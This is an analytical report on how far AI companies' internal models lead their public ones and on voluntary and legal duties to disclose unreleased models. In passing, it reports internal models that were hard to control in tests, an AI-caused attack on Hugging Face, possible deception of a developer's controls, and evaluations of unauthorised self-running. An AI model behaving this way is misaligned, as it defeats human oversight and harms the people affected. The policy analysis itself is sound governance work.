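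Astra's starting date in the table comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI agents and includes figures for experiments on Astra-class models from July 20. Some version must have existed earlier, because OpenAI paused part of Astra's training after the Hugging Face attack that month. But training a model further is different from giving it to engineers as a coding assistant, so the six weeks are weak evidence of how long staff worked with it.

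The short gaps in the table belong to models that the companies chose to release, so they do not establish that the time gap has shrunk since GPT-4. The gaps for Model 2 and OpenAI's next-generation model are still growing, unless customers are already using one of them under another name. An average of the released models would leave out these gaps, which may turn out to be the longest.

### Turning weeks into capability

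METR's "time horizon" gives a rough idea of how much better a model with a three-month lead might be. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon of public models doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly about software, and the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

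If today's internal model matches the public model of a few months from now, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, its time horizon is 2^(months ahead ÷ 3.6) times that of the current public model. A three-month lead would make it about 1.8 times as long.

| Lead | Factor | Internal time horizon if the public one is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.1 | 31 hours |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 | 35 hours |
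| 3 months | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours |

A lead of a given length now represents more progress than it used to. According to a January update from METR (2026), the time horizon in its original data doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so GPT-4's seven-month lead amounted to about one doubling. At the current pace, a doubling takes a little over three and a half months.

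The calculation assumes that a company releases its internal models in order and after the same delay each time. METR plots models by release date, so models that are never released don't appear in the trend. Progress at a single company also comes in jumps, so a company that finishes a big new model every four months may have almost no lead one day and a large one the next. The calculation gives a figure in between.

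The time horizon in hours is much less certain than its doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a three-month lead would multiply the time horizon by about 1.7 to 1.9. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

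A model that can handle tasks 1.8 times as long isn't necessarily 1.8 times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rose more steadily with task length, so this unevenness matters less for today's models.

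A lead in software may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in subjects where answers are harder to check.

Even in software and research, people's real tasks are messier than test questions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from tests with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that difference probably comes from comparing different kinds of work. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work figure grew far more slowly from June to October than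 the extrapolations predict. If so, a lead of a few months makes less difference to real work than the table above suggests.

### The few measured leads are small

Direct comparisons between internal and public models are rare. In Anthropic's August figures, Model 2 was about 1.5 index points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a newer comparison, in a chart of Anthropic's scores on the same kind of index.

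In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew that chart in several ways. Two models labelled "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early" have the same dates as public models, and dprkay, not METR, infers that each pair consists of different checkpoints from one pretraining run. The scores within the pairs differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent rate of 29 points a year. These differences don't establish that both unreleased models were ahead, since an "early" version could easily be the weaker of the two.

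Converting points into weeks depends on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR concluded that they are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's estimate from the index alone is 1.9 times, which implies that the models used to gain about 15 points a year, compared with 29 today.

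At the old rate of progress, a gap of 1.65 points would have equaled nearly six weeks instead of three. But faster progress also means that if a company waits three months to release a model, customers are about 7 points behind when they get it, up from about 4.

The chart may also be a poor guide to what METR saw, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

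Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents at these companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task needed strategic judgment or stealth. METR was investigating whether such agents could start running without permission, and its executive summary doesn't compare them with public models. Such a comparison would have dated quickly, because Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's staff eight days into the four-week assessment.

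### Reports of far more powerful models

The strongest claim about the gap comes from anonymous sources. On November 24, Mills reported in Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates described advances in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research that had shocked researchers. They also said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests.

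According to the sources, people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the control problems could be fixed. Mills writes that the internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

In their replies, the companies neither confirmed nor disputed the size of the gap. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and mentioned that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

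Mills gives no test score or task length for any of these models. "Far more powerful" could describe a general improvement like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, or a model that is exceptional at mathematics but ordinary at most other things. Two dozen sources is a lot for a report like this, but they are not two dozen independent measurements, because many of them may have used the same model or heard about it from the same colleagues. Alarmed employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter.

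OpenAI has publicly supported part of the claim. On September 8 it announced that a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, in a post reproduced in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). Five days earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra had called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", which would still be accurate if OpenAI already had a better model that it had not broadly deployed. But OpenAI described the newer model without giving general test scores. The solution also took about 10,000 agents working at once, so the model's intelligence was only part of the reason for its success.

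These claims can be true even though the measured leads are only a few weeks, because both companies could have finished much better models since the summer. The small leads also come only from Anthropic, while the clearest public statement about a large lead comes from OpenAI.

In late 2026, both companies most likely had a model clearly better than the one they were selling, with a lead of several weeks to several months. Nobody has published good evidence of a one-year lead, which on METR's trend would mean that the internal model could handle tasks ten times as long as the public one could.

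### What early access is worth

The most direct statement about an internal model's practical value comes from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Two days after Astra's release, Sottiaux wrote that it "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available." In the same post, which Liberty reproduces, Sottiaux said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had brought some plans forward by six months. Work planned for the middle of 2027 would instead ship at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference in late September.

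The claim is large and imprecise. Late September to the middle of the next year is closer to nine months, and Sottiaux did not say which plans had moved or how many. Sottiaux was also promoting a product that had just gone on sale. But telling customers that the company had been using it to get ahead of everyone else is an odd way to sell it, which makes the statement a little more believable.

OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top 10% of users each used more than $7,000 worth.

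These figures measure the value of using AI heavily, not the value of having it early. They cover all agents, including those not running on Astra. OpenAI had restricted Astra to more secure research environments on August 7, so a good part of the work in mid-August probably came from models that customers, including rivals, could also use.

OpenAI says the overall pace of research progress probably won't increase as fast as the amount of work agents do. In August, researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little of the high-level planning.

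The August restrictions were a small natural experiment in doing without the best model. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total for reinforcement learning. The figures don't show whether the added work on other models was as useful as the work it replaced.

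Early access is most valuable if it helps to build the next model. Liberty asks whether a private lead grows faster than rivals can copy it. If each unreleased model speeds up the next one, releasing a model doesn't let rivals catch up fully. There are some signs of this. According to Axios, OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and said this was the first time it had done so. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI. If so, on the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, instead of twice as fast. METR calls the guess very uncertain, and the figure covers all AI, including models that customers already had.

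### Why the gap widens and shrinks

Competition usually pushes companies to release models sooner, because if they wait too long, a rival may sell something better. But selling a model that is good at AI research also helps competitors. Liberty cites a report that Meta, which develops its own models, spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

Safety work widens the gap between internal and public models if it delays only releases, but can narrow the gap if it also delays training. OpenAI delayed both with Astra. The later release left customers further behind OpenAI's staff, but holding back training for future versions slowed the work that would have put staff further ahead again. If models are becoming harder to control, as the sources in the Axios report fear, each release may be delayed longer than the last, and the gap will widen unless companies slow training too.

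Computing costs tend to keep internal models ahead of public ones because a company can afford to run a model for its own researchers long before it can afford to run it for millions of people. Few customers would pay $600 a day for an assistant. The gap closes when the developer gets better chips or distils the model into a cheaper one. Internal use can be limited too, because chips that serve researchers or monitor their agents can't serve paying customers at the same time.

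Part of the gap can also remain after a release. Most customers can't use Astra's full hacking abilities, so OpenAI's security team may stay ahead of the public in hacking long after the model goes on sale.

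## What have developers promised to disclose about models used only inside the company?

Some developers have promised to tell the public about models they use only inside the company, which may be months ahead of anything on sale. Whether a promise covers a particular model usually depends on how dangerous the company thinks the model is. These promises are voluntary and separate from developers' legal duties in California and the EU.

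Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most specific of the developers' commitments. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI has a rule for models at the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework, and explained the rule in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks. In September 2026, Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

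| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models | White House accord (all five developers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal models? | Yes | Yes, during development | Yes, in general terms ("training and deployment") |
| What triggers action? | Much greater risk than models already analysed | Reaching the Critical level, or a forecast that the model will | Training or deploying a frontier model |
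| Must the company publish anything? | Yes, an analysis of the risks | No, it must add safeguards | No, it must report to a committee of its board |
| By when? | Every 3–6 months, or 30 days after deciding that a model is much riskier | No deadline to publish | No deadline to publish |
| Who may redact? | Anthropic | Nothing to redact | Nothing to redact |

### Which internal models Anthropic has to report

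Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The August report was published the full 30 days after its coverage date of July 15. The next is due by the middle of February 2027.

A report must include every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed. It must include an internal model only if staff are using it on the coverage date and Anthropic has decided, by the time it publishes, that two conditions hold:

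- The model could pose risks from automated research or from high-stakes misalignment, such as an AI agent sabotaging the company's work.
- Those risks are significantly greater than the risks of models in an earlier risk report.

A model that does large-scale research with full autonomy always counts.

Other dangers don't require Anthropic to include an internal model in the report. Anthropic has a threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but its rules for internal models don't include it. The policy has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic (2026) covers hacking in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements.

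If Anthropic trained another model with a lead in hacking like Mythos Preview's, and only Anthropic's staff used it, the Responsible Scaling Policy would not require Anthropic to report the model for its hacking ability alone. The model might still qualify, because a misaligned model does more damage if it hacks well. Leaving misuse out of the reporting requirement is reasonable as long as the model has no customers to misuse it, but less reasonable if somebody steals the weights.

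Anthropic doesn't define "publicly deployed" in the policy. The term clearly covers a model on sale to everyone and excludes one that only staff can use. But Anthropic released Mythos Preview to about 50 selected organisations, and under this wording Anthropic decides which rule covers a release like that.

Anthropic probably had to include Model 2 in the August report. The requirement depended on how a model compared with those in the February report, and Model 2 was far more capable than the strongest of them, Opus 4.6.

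### When a stronger model arrives between reports

Anthropic's second rule requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. A system card counts as a public analysis for this comparison.

The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that a new model is much riskier. The policy sets no time limit for that decision, so it could come long after staff begin using the model. For example, the system card for Mythos Preview, which came out before the current wording, appeared 42 days after staff got an early version. That would have met the current deadline if Anthropic had taken at least 12 days to decide that the model was much riskier.

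Model 2 probably didn't trigger the 30-day rule, because Anthropic had already published a system card for Mythos 5 and considered Model 2 only slightly more capable overall. Anthropic could have kept using Model 2 without telling anyone until the August report was due.

The same could happen again. The company never has to report a new internal model that is no riskier than Model 2. If a model is much riskier than Model 2 but no riskier than some newer public model with a system card, the company can wait until the next report to disclose it. If staff began using such a model on July 16, the day after the last coverage date, the public might not hear of it until mid-February, seven months later.

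The rule is less clear about a model that staff use for a few months and then drop before the next coverage date. Anthropic promises to discuss decisions to deploy models internally between reports, but this promise applies to "in-scope" models, which Anthropic defines partly by whether they are in use on the coverage date.

However, Anthropic has to compare each new model with the ones it has analysed in public, not with the last internal one. A series of secret models, each slightly riskier than the one before, would therefore eventually trigger the 30-day rule.

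### What Anthropic can leave out

For each model a report must cover, Anthropic promises test results, a description of its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. It can analyse similar models as a group. It doesn't promise to disclose a model's size, training compute or the date staff began using it.

Anthropic may redact text for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or people's privacy, among other reasons. Since July it has promised to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a short justification. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report.

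Anthropic must give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could notice if a redaction hid something serious. Before July, everyone with regular clearance received the unredacted version. Anthropic says it narrowed the group because some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

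Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if a public reader could not properly judge Anthropic's conclusions because important information is missing. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this description.

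A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the previous rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is close to the second condition, although METR used a different baseline. Whether the next review is compulsory could therefore depend on redactions.

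The Trust can also ask for a review of any report. Reviewers then see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and they assess whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, but they can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

Anthropic describes risk reports as "subject to review by independent external parties" on its Transparency Hub page about voluntary commitments. Readers could take this to mean that every report gets an external review, which the policy does not promise.

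### OpenAI promises safeguards

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that models need extra safeguards during development if they have reached the Critical level or OpenAI forecasts that they will, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". Its answer doesn't commit OpenAI to telling the public that such a model exists.

OpenAI added that it had no Critical models as of November 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model.

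The threshold is also very high, and a model can evidently do real harm from inside a company without reaching it. The research prototype that was the main cause of the Hugging Face attack in July was never designated Critical, since Astra was the first model to be given that designation. Unless OpenAI had forecast that the prototype would reach that level, the rule for Critical models would not have required extra safeguards for it.

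OpenAI has disclosed more than this rule requires. Weeks before releasing Astra, it announced that the model might be Critical, and it later revealed that it had an even stronger model. But OpenAI could stay silent about the next such model without breaking its promise about Critical ones.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers models below the Critical level too. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. The document also addresses the disclosure of incidents, but OpenAI could still keep an internal model secret if it causes no incident, even if it is much better than the public one.

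Outside assessors may also disclose information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, and includes terms for publishing their findings.

### What Google, Meta and xAI agreed to

The White House accord is two pages long, and its signatories include the heads of Google, Meta and xAI. According to Mascellino, it describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

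1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems it shouldn't.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

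The first layer applies to unreleased models because its wording includes "training." The accord is also broader than OpenAI's rule for Critical models, because it applies even to models that haven't reached a particular level of danger.

None of the four layers includes a report to the public. Google could train a model far better than Gemini 4, monitor it carefully, have an auditor confirm that the monitoring works and tell its board everything. This would meet all the accord's terms, but the public would still not know that the model existed.

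The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### What companies said about their practices

The Future of Life Institute survey covers what companies do, which can differ from what they promise. It lists OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai, but not Meta. Three of its questions concern "broad internal deployment", which roughly means making a model available to staff in general.

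One question was whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment. One answer was before, and another was after. A third was that only the tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) took place before.

Another question was what level of safety testing a company requires before broad internal deployment. The standard options ranged from "No formal risk management requirements" to the same effort as for an external release. OpenAI chose none of them and instead gave its answer about Critical models, which doesn't show what it required for models below that level.

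The last of the three questions listed specific safeguards. Companies reported filtering against misuse, limiting who can use helpful-only models, and keeping records of all internal use for at least 30 days. One answered that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that varied with the product and the type of harm, from which an outsider can learn very little. No company selected the options for analysing all internal use for abnormal activity or for live monitoring that can change suspicious outputs.

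These answers are a year old, and nobody outside the companies appears to have checked them. Practices have changed since, including how closely Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal models. The survey is still valuable because rival companies answered the same questions, and their answers show that they had no common standard in late 2025.

### What nobody has promised

All these commitments are based on the premise that a model can be dangerous before its release, but they don't cover most of the unreleased models that a developer creates.

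Anthropic's reports cover only internal models that are in use. Anthropic doesn't have to report a model that it finishes, tests and then stores, however capable the model is. It also doesn't have to report models it deletes or training runs it stops partway, and it hasn't promised to say how many models it has. Neither OpenAI's rule nor the accord covers any of this.

Some of the omissions are sensible. A list of every abandoned experiment would be long and of little interest, and a deleted model can't hurt anyone. But a strong model in storage still poses a risk, because someone could steal it or the company could start using it the next day.

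Anthropic plans to keep records that could answer many of these questions. Its plan for highly automated research includes keeping logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and using AI to search them for problems. It promises to publish the status of this work and any noteworthy findings, but not the logs.

### How a company changes its own promise

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy at any time, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can weaken a promise this way, but it must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences.

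Anthropic uses this power often. Five versions took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny, such as an April change that let the Trust request a review. Others loosened requirements on Anthropic, such as a July change that allowed a report to be up to 30 days out of date when published. Anthropic said the extra time would make the reports more thorough.

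An older example shows how a company can change a rule that it finds hard to keep. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders would probably never have discovered such a trivial delay, so the company deserves credit for its honesty. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining plausibly that testing every three months had pushed staff towards frequent tests instead of better ones.

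The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risks of its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It replaced that commitment with plans it expects to achieve alone and recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow by itself. In return, it introduced the risk reports. Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

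Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that rivals could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, and they also apply to the risk reports, which the next version of the policy could make rarer or narrower.

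Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it took the steps it promised, such as publishing on time. The reviewer does not assess whether the company's judgements were correct.

### Should companies say more?

The companies have good reasons to keep some things private. A competitor could save a lot of money by learning how a model was trained, and a hacker could exploit a detailed account of its safeguards. Even knowing that a model exists can help rivals, because it shows them that a certain level of ability is achievable. A company that discloses more than its competitors faces these disadvantages alone. Reporting also takes up the time of the people who do the safety work.

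These reasons are much weaker for the facts outsiders most need than for technical details. Those facts include whether staff are using a model better than the public one, when they started using it, and roughly how much better it is. Anthropic published two comparative scores for Model 2 without revealing its size or how it was made. There is no obvious reason OpenAI or Google couldn't do the same every few months.

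Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight of AI. He also thinks that good practices spread through competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This competition could also spread risk reports if enough engineers care about them, but Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring.

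*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that, in addition to voluntary promises, Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts developing a new model or tries to deploy one internally. A federal agency or a licensed auditor would provide outside oversight. The assessments would begin much earlier than Anthropic's own duty to publish, which arises only once staff are using a model.

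News reports on the same essay differ on what Anthropic is delaying, which shows how hard it is to follow announcements that a company makes on its own terms. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters for internal models because only a delay in training would delay access for Anthropic's staff as well as its customers.

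Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to act on promises that depend on their competitors' models. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risks are contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It makes a related promise for when every competitor that will soon have one has strong safety measures. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. If rivals keep their best models secret, it may never have the evidence that would require it to delay.

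## What does the law require developers to disclose?

The main laws on unreleased models are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Under all three, developers must publish information about a particular model mainly when they release it. If only the developer's staff use a model, the state laws require confidential reports to a government office, and the EU law may require nothing.

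| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2, 2025, with fines since August 2, 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
| Company revenue | Above $500 million for most duties | Above $500 million for most duties | Any |
| Duties from training alone | Publish a safety framework | Register and publish a safety framework | Notify the Commission, if the model is meant for the EU market |
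| Duties from internal use | Confidential risk summaries | Confidential risk summaries | Unclear for most uses |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough formula for the training compute of some common language models: six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By this formula, training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens would take just over 10^26 operations, and training one with 100 billion weights on the same text would take just over 10^25, the EU's threshold.

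### California: confidential summaries

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations, including those for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

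The law covers a company that starts a large enough training run, even if the company never releases the resulting model. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and how it protects unreleased weights. But the framework describes procedures and doesn't have to mention any particular unreleased model.

A company must publish a report on a specific model only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. A large developer must then summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so METR could test a model for months without triggering a public report. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners would count, assuming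 the model was above the compute threshold, because the partners used it for real security work.

For internal use, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk. The default is every three months, but the developer can specify another "reasonable schedule". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

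- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't require the summary to include a model's name, size, test scores or the date staff began using it. A company could apparently cover all its internal models in one summary. The public can't obtain the summaries because they are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but it doesn't have to report on the summaries.

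Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. If spies stole an unreleased model's weights, the theft itself would count only if it led to death or bodily injury.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much can fall outside this definition. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI could still have had to report the attack if its models had deceived the company to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to bring it out. The attack began during a test of hacking, which was not necessarily designed to bring out deception, so lawyers could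 reasonably disagree about whether the provision applied.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A company could therefore be fined for lying about the danger of a secret model, but it would not break this rule by never mentioning the model in public.

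### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person able to tell the authorities that a company's summary is wrong. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't use a contract to stop them from disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it can't punish them for doing so.

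These protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not leaks to newspapers. They also exclude an engineer who uses a secret model every day but has no responsibility for safety, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. But the employee still has to notice the problem, understand that it may be illegal and risk their career by reporting it.

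### New York: a register of companies

New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's wording. The original covered only models that cost more than $100 million in compute to train, but the final version uses California's threshold.

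The main addition in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a register. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew the statement at least every two years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

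The duty covers "developing" a model, so training alone can trigger it. The statement identifies the company, its owners, its addresses and its contacts, but doesn't list its models. The office will publish the names of the companies that file.

New York's requirements for summaries on internal use are much like California's, except that New York's office must agree to any schedule other than every three months and may pass the summaries to other government bodies. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did.

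Summaries and incident reports are confidential in New York too. The exemption for summaries cites section 1421 of the law, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. This is probably a drafting error, though a journalist seeking the summaries might argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

New York's law has no whistleblower section. It also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It would not cover a model that a company trained and used entirely in California, but it would probably cover one used by engineers in a Manhattan office.

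The office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements when it writes its rules. It could ask for a list of internal models, which California's law doesn't require.

### The EU: notice before training

The AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of the three laws and by far the largest fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

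Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notice period begins then. The Commission could hear about a model months before it exists. The notice must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how the company made it. Neither state law requires notice of a particular model this early.

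This duty probably doesn't cover a model that a company never intended to release. A company becomes a "provider" by placing a model on the EU market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the duty to notify applies to systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market".

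The rules for counting compute leave out other unreleased models. A developer doesn't have to count failed experiments whose results it discards. It also doesn't have to count the compute used to train a larger model that serves as a teacher for a smaller one, though it does have to count the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher. If a company keeps the teacher in-house and sells only the smaller model, and the smaller model's total stays under 10^25 floating-point operations, the Commission might receive no notice of either model.

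However, the Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large pretraining run as the same model. The Act therefore covers an unreleased checkpoint or helpful-only variant of a model sold in Europe as part of that model. EU duties for Mythos 5 would extend to Anthropic's Model 2 if Model 2 came from further training of Mythos 5, but not if it came from a new pretraining run. Anthropic has not said which.

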